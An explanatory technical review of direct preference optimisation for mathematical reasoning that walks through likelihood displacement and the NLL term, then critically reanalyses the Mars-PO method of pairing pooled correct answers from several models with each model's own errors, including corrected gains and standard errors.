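# Training language models on preference pairs drawn from several models: a shared correct answer against each model's own errors

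## Background: preference pairs and direct preference optimisation

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of answers to the same prompt, where one answer counts as better than the other. It became widespread as a way to make chatbots helpful and polite, with people judging the answers. Researchers have also tried using it to improve reasoning. In mathematics, a program can judge the answers because most exercise problems have a known answer. *Mars-PO* (Lou, Wang and An, 2024) builds its pairs from several models. The better answer comes from a pool of correct solutions contributed by all the models, and the worse one is a mistake made by the model being trained. Whether this is a sensible way to build pairs depends a good deal on how the training uses them.

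### Sampling answers and labelling them

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny for a solution a few hundred tokens long, so people work with its logarithm.

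Because a model draws each token at random, it can give different solutions to the same problem on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher values make unlikely tokens more probable. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used temperature 0 to grade their models on a single sample per problem, and 0.7 to generate a hundred samples per problem.

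A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels record only which answer is preferred, so both answers can be wrong or both can be right.

For mathematics, the easiest way to assign the labels is an answer check, which automatically compares the final answer with the known correct one. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) designed the problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* for this kind of check. Every solution puts its final answer inside a box command, and a program compares the contents of the box with the reference, after some tidying so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal. The program ignores everything outside the box, so some solutions with bad working pass. Cobbe and colleagues noted this problem in 2021, and *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under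 Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the same complaint against mathematics benchmarks in general.

A reward model is a neural network that takes an answer and outputs a score. Developers usually collect pairs of answers with human labels, take a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and train it to give the preferred answer the higher number. Unlike an answer check, such a model can rank two correct solutions against each other, but it can also be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues trained a similar model, a "verifier" that estimates whether a solution is correct, and used it to pick the best of many samples. Accuracy rose until they sampled about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wider searches finding solutions that fool the verifier.

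### The DPO loss

The older way to train on preferences has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward, the ideal model under the drift penalty has a known form: the starting model's probability for an answer, multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that formula for the reward gives the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts one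 reward from the other. For a single pair this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and training minimises the average over all pairs.

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen answer and *y_l* the rejected one. The learner, π_θ, is the model being trained. The reference, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the learner from before training. The fraction is the probability of an answer *y* under the learner divided by its probability under the reference. Its logarithm, the log-ratio ρ, starts at zero and turns positive if training has made the answer more probable. The margin is β times the difference between the two log-ratios, chosen minus rejected. The constant β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The logistic function σ maps the margin to a number between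 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that a judge would prefer the chosen answer.

A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with both gradients scaled by β times a weight, σ(−margin). The weight is close to 1 when the log-ratios put the pair in the wrong order, one half at the start of training, and close to 0 once the learner separates the two answers widely. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

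If training has given the chosen answer a log-ratio of +2, it is about seven times as likely as before, and a rejected answer with a log-ratio of −3 is about a twentieth as likely. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The loss is then about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start, and the pair's weight in the update is about 0.38, roughly three quarters of its starting value. With β at 0.4, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2, a loss of 0.13 and a weight of 0.12. A larger β keeps the learner nearer the reference because the loss and weight become small after less change in the log-ratios.

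### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they are −5 and −10 instead, the difference is still 5, so the margin, loss and weight do not change. But the learner is now about 150 times less likely to produce the chosen answer than when training began.

| State of the learner (β = 0.1) | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight | Probability of chosen answer |
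|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | unchanged |
| First case | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | about 7 times higher |
| Second case | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | about 150 times lower |

This happens in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss during training. The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up, but both answers depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes the rejected answer less likely can also make the chosen answer less likely if the network represents the two similarly.

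Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the lost probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, such as the same solution in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers. They produced catastrophic displacement in a very small setting, training models on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose.

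In a larger experiment on safety, the team sampled two responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked the better refusal as chosen, and ran DPO. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Although the training was meant only to make the model refuse, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Which pairs cause displacement matters for mathematics, where a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem may share most of their text. Pal and colleagues, in *Smaug* (2024), had suggested that displacement comes from pairs that differ by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting a general-purpose preference dataset by edit distance and training on slices of it. Edit distance did not predict how much displacement occurred. The similarity of the two answers in the model's internal representations did, and ranking the slices by that similarity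 matched their ranking by displacement exactly. Shared wording is therefore at best a rough warning sign. Displacement is also not always worth fixing. Razin and colleagues think much of it is harmless, because DPO has often improved general instruction-following.

### The NLL term

A common remedy is to add a second loss that looks at the chosen answer alone. This negative log-likelihood term, or NLL term, is minus the learner's log-probability for the chosen answer, usually divided by the answer's length in tokens:

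$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The constant α sets the strength of the ordinary loss for training a model to imitate a text, applied here to the chosen answer. This loss grows whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely, regardless of how the rejected answer's probability changes.

Suppose that in the two cases above the chosen answer is 200 tokens long and has a log-probability of −40 under the reference. In the first case the learner's log-probability is −38 and the NLL term is 0.19. In the second they are −45 and 0.225. With α at 1 the totals are about 0.66 and 0.70, so the loss is now slightly lower in the first case. The NLL term matters more as training goes on. At a margin of 0.5, DPO pushes up the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength of 0.038 (β times the weight), compared with 0.005 for the NLL term. At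 a margin of 3, the DPO push has also fallen to about 0.005, while the NLL push is unchanged. The NLL term does not push down the rejected answer's log-probability.

Mars-PO includes this term, following Pang and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), though Lou and colleagues say its purpose is to preserve the model's base knowledge and prevent overfitting to the preferences. There is decent evidence that the term counters displacement, but it may not be the best remedy. In the refusal experiment, adding an NLL term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but training without it on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates more. If this result also holds for reasoning, the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the added loss term.

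### On-policy and off-policy data

Pairs also differ in where their answers come from. Data is on-policy when the learner produced it in its current state, and off-policy when it came from anywhere else, whether from people, another model, or a stored dataset. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, apply this definition strictly, so answers the learner wrote before training began become off-policy as soon as its parameters change. Many researchers use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything sampled from the model they are about to train.

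The standard DPO pipeline samples both answers from the reference model, so the learner could plausibly have written either one. When a pair instead combines another model's correct solution with the learner's own mistake, the learner may have given the chosen answer a very low probability before training. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem for datasets whose source model is unavailable. They recommended first training a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

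However, DPO can learn from off-policy answers without displacement. Razin and colleagues also ran it on refusal data written by a varied set of other models and labelled by human raters. The chosen answers became more likely, and refusal rates held up. The two datasets differed in more than who wrote the answers, so this is weak evidence about the effect of authorship.

### The two tests

Most experiments on these pairs use two problem sets, each split into a training part that supplies prompts and a test part. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.

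Both were hard when they appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that the models they tried on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and estimated from the trend that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), OpenAI's o1 was close to a perfect score by December 2024.

Current models have largely saturated both MATH and GSM8K. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. That spread is smaller than the paper's estimate of the noise. By August 2026, the leading developers covered by *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) no longer reported MATH-500 scores. The *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues,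 2026) ranks GSM8K 140th of 158 benchmarks for continued usefulness. It covers 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, only 10 of which came with a GSM8K score.

Smaller and older models can still have plenty of room to improve, especially on MATH, so these tests can show gains from a new training method. Small gains should be interpreted with the standard error in mind. With roughly 1,000 test problems in GSM8K, a score near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A score near 50% on MATH, which has 5,000 problems, has about the same standard error.

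## How the pairs are built

Mars-PO gives the same problems to several language models and builds a separate set of preference pairs for each one. The models are agents only in the sense that each answers independently, without access to the others' output. Each model is also trained in turn.

### One round of training

Suppose there are K agents and each draws N answers to a problem *x*. A round then goes like this:

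1. Each agent samples its N answers, which makes K × N answers in total.
2. The answer check splits the answers of agent *k* into a correct set *C_k* and a wrong set *W_k*.
3. A reward model scores all the correct answers, whoever wrote them, and the best-scored ones go into a pool *P* that all agents share.
4. For each agent, a program pairs answers from the pool (chosen) with that agent's own wrong answers (rejected), and keeps a limited number of these pairs.
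5. Each agent trains on its own pairs, using the DPO loss plus the NLL term.
6. The updated agents sample new answers, and the next round begins.

If the pool keeps the *m* best-scored answers, the pairs for agent *k* come from

$$P(x) = \text{top}_m\Big(\bigcup_{j=1}^{K} C_j(x)\Big), \qquad D_k(x) \subseteq P(x) \times W_k(x)$$

so the number of possible pairs is the size of the pool times the number of wrong answers the agent gave.

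Most of this procedure comes from an earlier recipe for a single model. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled many answers from one model, paired correct answers with incorrect ones, trained the model on these pairs with DPO plus the NLL term, and repeated the process. Lou and colleagues replaced the model's own correct answers with the ranked pool and kept similar settings.

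| Setting | Lou and colleagues | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | several | one |
| Samples per problem, GSM8K | 40 | 30 |
| Samples per problem, MATH | 30 | 20 |
| Pairs selected per problem | 15 | 10 on GSM8K, 15 on MATH |
| Temperature | 0.8, later 1.2 | 0.8, later 1.3 on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH |
| β | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1 on GSM8K |
| Rounds | 3 | 4 on GSM8K, 3 on MATH |

Sampling is a large part of the work. GSM8K and MATH each have about 7,500 training problems, so drawing 40 samples per problem on all of GSM8K produces roughly 300,000 answers per agent per round. At 15 pairs per problem, each agent would train on at most about 112,000 pairs.

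### The ranker

Lou and colleagues took their reward model from Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the developers trained this reward model on about 618,000 English and Chinese problems, with six sampled answers to each. They checked each answer to label it right or wrong, and threw out problems where all six were right or all six were wrong. The loss pushed the score of each right answer above that of each wrong answer to the same problem.

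That loss never compared two right answers. In Mars-PO, ordering right answers is the reward model's only job.

It may still do this tolerably well. A solution that reaches the right number through bad working probably resembles the wrong solutions in the training data, so it should get a low score. Ranking would then remove some of the flawed solutions that the answer check lets through. But the score could also reflect style. The Qwen developers used the same reward model to train their own instruct models with reinforcement learning, giving right answers more reward the higher they scored. A Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct agent has therefore already been trained to score well with this ranker, and in a mixed team its answers might displace equally good ones from other agents.

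### Three agents on one problem

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each sample four answers to one problem. Three of A's answers are correct, one of B's is, and none of C's are. The reward model scores A's correct answers at 2.1, 1.7 and 0.4, and B's at 1.2. If the pool keeps the best two answers, both come from A.

| Agent | Correct | Wrong | Answers in the pool | Possible pairs with the pool | Possible pairs from its own samples alone |
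|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 × 4 = 0 |

Model C gains the most from the pool. It never solved the problem, so its own samples contain no correct answer to pair with its errors. Drawing the correct answer from the pool gives it eight pairs.

B also gets more pairs, but the ranking discards the correct solution B wrote in its own words, because that solution came third. B trains towards A's solutions instead.

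Agent A gains no new solutions from the pool, because both of its pairs contain only its own answers. Without the pool, it would have had three pairs. When one agent supplies the whole pool for a problem, Mars-PO amounts to ordinary single-model training for that agent, with a reward model choosing among its correct answers.

In this example, the weakest agent has four times as many possible pairs as the strongest. The limit of 15 would even this out at realistic sample sizes. With a pool of five answers, for instance, an agent needs only three mistakes to reach the limit.

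### When no pair can be formed

Each pair needs a correct answer from the shared pool and one of the agent's own incorrect answers. If every agent fails a problem, the pool is empty and no agent can train on that problem. If one agent gets all its samples right, it has no incorrect answer to use and can't train on the problem, though the others may still be able to.

An agent with mistakes but no correct answer, like C, can form pairs only by taking a correct answer from the pool. Repeated sampling makes this less common. If an agent solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, 30 independent samples have a 79% chance of including at least one correct answer (1 − 0.95^30). In the other 21% of cases, pooling supplies one if another agent has solved the problem. Pooling matters more on problems the agent solves even less often.

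A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 21% chance of producing no wrong answer in 30 samples. At 99%, the chance is 74%. Other agents' wrong answers can't make up the shortage, because the method draws negatives only from the model being trained. The shortage should get worse as that model improves. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pang and colleagues' usable pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. They raised the sampling temperature in later rounds to try to get enough wrong answers, and the higher temperature in Mars-PO should have a similar effect.

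An agent in C's position can also get a positive more simply, without other models, if the dataset includes written solutions, as GSM8K and MATH do. Pang and colleagues added GSM8K's human-written solutions to the chosen side so that it would never be empty. Pooling has a clearer advantage on problems that come with a final answer but no worked solution, such as those in ARC, where Pang and colleagues had to drop any question their model never got right.

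### What the description leaves open

Lou and colleagues do not say how they pick the 15 pairs, and different rules could produce quite different training data. Suppose the pool has five correct answers and the learner made ten mistakes, which gives 50 possible pairs. A program that starts with the highest-scoring correct answer would pair it with all ten mistakes and the runner-up with five, so the learner would see only two correct answers. Pang and colleagues instead stepped through the correct and wrong answers together, restarting a list whenever it ran out. That rule would use each correct answer three times, but the last five pairs would repeat the first five. Random selection would usually include most of the pool without favouring the top answer.

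They also leave out the size of the pool and the share of positives that each agent contributes. The share matters because it determines how much of the training resembles the single-model recipe. If 80% of an agent's chosen answers are its own, pooling has changed little for that agent, but if only 5% are, it is learning almost entirely from other models.

A similar method published a month later shows how uneven the shares can be. For each of a large set of general instructions, *Weighted-Reward Preference Optimization for Implicit Model Fusion* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) sampled five answers from each of ten models and used a reward model to pick the best of the 50. Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 supplied 28% of the winners and Phi-3-medium 2.5%. The top three models supplied 56%. Strength alone does not explain the shares, since Gemma2-9B-IT supplied 9.9% of the winners and DeepSeek-V2-Chat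 only 6.2%, even though DeepSeek-V2-Chat scored higher on all three benchmarks in the paper. The reward model's biases probably account for some of this, and I know of no reason to expect a mathematics ranker to be free of such biases.

The last problem is that Lou and colleagues' printed formula for the NLL term lacks its minus sign. As printed, the term would reward the model for making the chosen answer less likely, and because a log-probability has no lower limit, the loss could keep falling as the model unlearned every correct solution in the pool. This is almost certainly a misprint, since Pang and colleagues include the minus sign, and a model trained on the printed formula would be very unlikely to show the accuracy gains that Lou and colleagues report. Any reimplementation needs to restore the sign.

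### Other training methods with several agents

In some methods also called "multi-agent", the agents work together on an answer. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for different roles: one drafts a solution, one criticises it, and one writes a revised answer. With three samples at each stage, every question yields 27 complete attempts. A revision scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not, a critique gets the average score of the revisions that follow it, and a draft gets the average score of its critiques. Each preference pair compares two outputs from the same role given the same input. At test time the three models work in sequence. With a vote over three runs, they reached 57.25% on MATH, compared with 52.5% for a vote over three answers from the untrained model. In Mars-PO, by contrast, every agent attempts the whole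 problem, and each trained agent can answer alone.

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model read and respond to each other's reasoning. They had no answer key, so they treated answers that agreed with the final majority as chosen and those that disagreed as rejected. In Mars-PO, the models don't respond to each other, and the labels are based on known answers, so a common mistake cannot be labeled as chosen.

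*CoCoA* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs the combined output of several agents with the answer of one. A single 8B model plays three roles in answering factual questions. The first writes down what the model already knows, the second summarises retrieved documents, and the third reasons over both. The chosen answer joins these pieces into one long text, and the rejected answer is a direct reply from the same model. The DPO data consists of 1,151 cases where the direct reply was wrong and the longer procedure got the answer right. These pairs teach one model to reproduce the whole procedure, so the chosen and rejected answers differ in format as well as correctness. In Mars-PO, both answers are complete solutions, and neither records several agents working together.

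### Four premises

The case for Mars-PO's pairs rests on four premises:

1. The pool holds correct answers that the learner lacks.
2. The learner can learn from answers it did not write.
3. The learner's own errors are the most useful negatives.
4. Correctness is what separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

The pool can give a learner a correct answer to a problem it never solved, or higher-scoring answers to one it did. In the example, C had no correct answer, while B had one and received two that the reward model scored higher. C's kind of gain is easy to establish by counting the problems that the learner never solves and another agent does. B's depends on whether a higher-scoring solution is better to learn from, which is much less certain when the reward model's training never compared correct answers with each other. An agent that already writes most of the pool has little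 to gain either way.

A correct solution is also of little use if the learner cannot learn from it. When the Qwen developers chose problems for reinforcement learning, they dropped those that their model solved fewer than two times in eight because they judged that it could not learn from them. Mars-PO gives C the most pairs on this sort of problem. Unlike a model learning only from its own samples, C sees a worked solution, but it is an open question whether a solution far outside the learner's usual output helps.

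Yang and colleagues have some direct evidence on this from general instruction-following. For each prompt, their full method paired a rejected answer from the learner with two chosen answers, one from the learner and one from the other models. With Llama3-8B-Instruct as the learner, removing its own chosen answer lowered the win rate against GPT-4 by 25.8 percentage points, while removing the other models' answer lowered it by only 3.5. When they first fine-tuned the learner on some of the other models' answers, the drops were 6.3 and 5.2 points. So the other models' answers helped when combined with the learner's own, but were a poor replacement for them unless the learner had first been fine-tuned on some of the other models' answers.

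The NLL term in Mars-PO might provide some of that practice, since it trains the learner to imitate the chosen answer. Pang and colleagues found the term essential when the samples came from one model. After one round on GSM8K, accuracy was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. They explicitly left open whether it is necessary when the answers come from other models.

The argument for using the learner's own errors as negatives is that making an answer less likely does little good if the learner would almost never have written it. Pang and colleagues found that when they trained only on correct answers, wrong answers became more likely too. This is a reason to include negatives of some kind, but it does not show whose negatives work best. To test that, one would keep the positives fixed and compare the learner's errors with errors from other agents.

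Pooling puts the premise about correctness most at risk. When both answers in a pair come from one model, the learner cannot use authorship to tell which was chosen. In the example, every chosen answer in C's pairs comes from A and every rejected one from C, so C could order all eight pairs correctly by favouring A's phrasing or layout, without learning any mathematics. The same is true for B, but not for A, whose pairs contain only its own writing. Yang and colleagues found that the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.2 when both came from the learner, and to more than 1.0 when the chosen answers came from other models. Better answers could explain part of that difference, but the learner could also be picking up on who wrote them.

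## What the original experiments found

Lou and colleagues tested Mars-PO on three open models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct from Alibaba, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL from DeepSeek, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Qwen and DeepSeek are mathematics specialists, while Llama is a general-purpose assistant. Qwen starts out much stronger than the other two, scoring 83% on MATH compared with about 51% for each of them. The ranker, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, has roughly ten times as many parameters as any of the three models.

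Each agent went through three rounds of training, with three passes over the pairs in each round. The weight on the NLL term, α, was 1. At test time, the agents answered without worked examples at temperature 0.

For comparison, Lou and colleagues tested each agent before training and after three other kinds of training. Two used DPO on pairs made entirely from the agent's own samples, one without the NLL term and one with it. The third was supervised fine-tuning on the pooled positives, without rejected answers.

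### The scores

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures in brackets are changes from the untrained agent in percentage points, recalculated from the accuracies.

| Training | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.60 | 83.36 | 87.94 | 51.76 | 85.60 | 50.38 |
| Mars-PO, round 1 | 95.75 (+0.15) | 83.52 (+0.16) | 89.12 (+1.18) | 53.52 (+1.76) | 88.96 (+3.36) | 55.48 (+5.10) |
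| Mars-PO, round 2 | 95.79 (+0.19) | 83.73 (+0.37) | 90.03 (+2.09) | 53.88 (+2.12) | 89.73 (+4.13) | 56.74 (+6.36) |
| Mars-PO, round 3 | 95.82 (+0.22) | 83.65 (+0.29) | 90.48 (+2.54) | 54.06 (+2.30) | 89.96 (+4.36) | 57.82 (+7.44) |
| DPO, own pairs | 89.61 (−5.99) | 72.24 (−11.12) | 87.32 (−0.62) | 51.44 (−0.32) | 79.08 (−6.52) | 42.48 (−7.90) |
| DPO plus NLL, own pairs | 90.14 (−5.46) | 81.24 (−2.12) | 88.55 (+0.61) | 51.52 (−0.24) | 81.96 (−3.64) | 43.08 (−7.30) |
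| Supervised, pool | 95.45 (−0.15) | 83.22 (−0.14) | 88.17 (+0.23) | 51.94 (+0.18) | 86.50 (+0.90) | 50.84 (+0.46) |

Llama gains the most by far, and about two thirds of its improvement on MATH comes in the first round. The later rounds add 1.3 and 1.1 points. Lou and colleagues raised both β and the sampling temperature after the first round, so those changes could explain the slowdown, as could diminishing returns.

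The paper's gain of "over 10%" is relative. Llama gained 5.10 points in the first round, which is 10.1% of its starting score of 50.38. Over all three rounds, the relative gain was 14.8%.

Four of the differences the paper reports are wrong by exactly one point. It lists DeepSeek's gains on GSM8K in the later rounds as 3.09 and 3.54, but the accuracies differ by 2.09 and 2.54. It lists DeepSeek's final gain on MATH as 3.30 instead of 2.30. It also lists Llama's supervised result on GSM8K as a loss of 0.10, although accuracy rose by 0.90, from 85.60 to 86.50. These look like subtraction errors, but all four favor Mars-PO, either by inflating its gains or by understating a competitor's result.

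Some of the accuracies also can't come from a single run through the test set. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model that answers each one once scores 95.75% with 1,263 correct answers and 95.83% with 1,264. Qwen's 95.79% in round two falls between these. Eight of the nine Mars-PO scores on GSM8K are impossible for this reason, compared with two of the twelve other scores. On MATH, each of the 5,000 test problems is worth 0.02 points, so every score should end in an even digit, but Qwen's scores for rounds two and three do not. Such numbers could come from averaging several runs or from copying errors. Every impossible score is within 0.04 points of a possible one, so correcting them would barely change the gains.

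### Which gains exceed sampling error

A different set of test problems of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. For a model with true accuracy *p* on *n* problems, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 0.7 points for Llama on MATH. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error because both scores vary. If we treat the two scores as independent, the three-round gains compare with their standard errors as follows.

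| Agent and test | Gain (points) | Extra problems solved | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.22 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.29 | about 15 | 0.74 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 2.54 | about 34 | 1.21 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 2.30 | 115 | 1.00 | 2.3 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 4.36 | about 58 | 1.27 | 3.4 |
| Llama, MATH | 7.44 | 372 | 0.99 | 7.5 |

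By this estimate, Llama's gains are real, DeepSeek's probably are, and Qwen's could easily be noise. The standard errors are somewhat too large because the trained and untrained agents answered the same problems and would tend to get the same ones wrong. Correcting for this probably wouldn't change the result for Qwen, because its gain on MATH would reach two standard errors only if no more than about 50 of the 5,000 answers switched between right and wrong during three rounds of training.

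However, these error estimates account only for the choice of test problems. Retraining the same agent on freshly sampled answers would also change the score somewhat, which matters most for a gain as marginal as DeepSeek's.

The supervised runs are all within one standard error of no change. The losses from own-pair DPO are at least four standard errors for Qwen and Llama, but within one for DeepSeek.

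Llama gained three times as much as DeepSeek on MATH, although they began within 1.4 points of each other, so the agents' starting scores do not explain who gained. Their earlier training may explain more. DeepSeek's developers had already applied reinforcement learning to mathematics problems, including ones from these two datasets, and Alibaba had trained the Qwen agent in a similar way. Llama had the least specialised training of the three, so it may have had the most left to learn from any decent mathematics data.

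### What the comparisons isolate

Supervised training on the pooled correct answers has almost no effect, and DPO on each model's own preference pairs makes results worse. Mars-PO combines the pooled answers with DPO's contrastive loss and improves results. This may mean that pooled positives and a model's own negatives help only when combined.

The supervised run supports half of that conclusion. It trains on the pooled positives without any negatives, so the gap between it and Mars-PO should reflect the value of contrasting right answers with wrong ones. After one round, Mars-PO scores higher than the supervised run on MATH by 4.6 points for Llama, 1.6 for DeepSeek and 0.3 for Qwen. So Llama did gain something from Mars-PO that it did not get from imitating correct answers alone.

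The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, may have been too low in the supervised runs. Lou and colleagues give a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ for training the agents. That is ordinary for DPO, but supervised fine-tuning commonly uses a rate ten or more times higher. If they used the same rate for the supervised runs, those runs may have changed the model too little to show what the pool can do by itself. The tiny changes in all six supervised scores would fit this explanation.

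The comparison with pairs from the model's own outputs is harder to interpret. Mars-PO and DPO plus NLL use the same loss and the same kind of negatives, but their positives differ in two ways. Mars-PO's positives come from several models, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of them. That selection could help a 7-billion-parameter learner even if every chosen solution were the learner's own.

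None of the runs in the table separates these effects. A run that could do so would pair each agent's own errors with the best of its own correct answers, as ranked by the same reward model. If Llama reached 55% on MATH that way, the other agents would have contributed little, but if it stayed near 43%, there would be strong evidence for pooling.

The sampling budgets also differ. On MATH, the pool contains 90 answers per problem, 30 from each agent, whereas an agent making its own pairs has only 30. Extra samples from the same agent would provide some of the missing correct answers. For an agent that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, tripling the samples raises the chance of at least one success from 79% to 99%. A fair test would give the single agent 90 samples per problem too.

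Every DPO run in the table uses the learner's own errors as negatives, so the results don't show whether those work better than another agent's errors. The case for own negatives in Mars-PO is an argument about how DPO works, and the paper provides no direct experimental support for it.

The models differ so much in strength that it is hard to say what using several of them contributed. If sampled accuracy is close to the scores in the table, Qwen writes about 45% of all correct answers on MATH before any ranking. The ranker may well raise that share, because Alibaba trained Qwen to score well on the same kind of reward model. Llama could then be learning mainly from one stronger model. A run with only Qwen's correct answers on the chosen side would show whether DeepSeek's and Llama's correct answers add anything. Without that run, Llama's 7.4-point gain is evidence that a model weak at math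 can learn from the mixture, but only weak evidence that the mixture works better than Qwen's correct answers alone.

### The poor baseline

Much of Mars-PO's lead over training a model on its own pairs comes from the own-pair training making the model worse. After one round, Llama trained with Mars-PO scores 12.4 points higher on MATH than Llama trained with DPO plus NLL on its own pairs, but 7.3 of those points come from the DPO plus NLL model falling below the untrained model. For Qwen, the lead is 2.3 points, and the same kind of drop accounts for 2.1 of them.

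This result is surprising because Pang and colleagues had used the same method, with much the same settings, to get large gains on GSM8K. Lou and colleagues introduce DPO plus NLL as a way to slightly improve reasoning, but it lowers five of their six scores.

Likelihood displacement, in which training makes the chosen answers less likely as well as the rejected ones, could explain part of the damage. The NLL term is supposed to prevent this, and adding it raises Qwen's MATH score from 72.2% to 81.2%. But Llama recovers only 0.6 points, so its drop probably has another cause, or comes from a form of displacement that the term was too weak to prevent.

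*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect problems. DPO assumes that a judge prefers the better answer with a probability that depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards. In mathematics, the correct answer is always preferred, so this probability is 1. Only an infinite difference in reward gives a probability of exactly 1, so the model that minimizes the loss assigns the wrong answer zero probability, however strong the drift penalty. A wrong solution often shares many of its tokens with a right one, and lowering its probability without limit can damage the steps they share.

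This might explain why pooled positives work better, since another model's solution probably shares less text with the learner's mistake. However, the same argument applies to any pairs that match a model's correct answers with its own wrong ones, including the pairs that worked for Pang and colleagues. It also doesn't explain DeepSeek's results, because training on its own pairs did that model almost no harm.

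Stale data is another possible explanation for the gap. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO experiments on mathematics with the same Llama3.1-8B-Instruct model. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the training answers, while in the online version the model kept writing new ones as it trained. Online training did much better, and so did a version that updated the answer-writing model only periodically. The own-pair runs in Lou and colleagues' comparison look like the offline version, so a better baseline was available. But staleness cannot explain the whole gap, because the answers in the first round of Mars-PO were just as old and Llama still gained 5.1 points.

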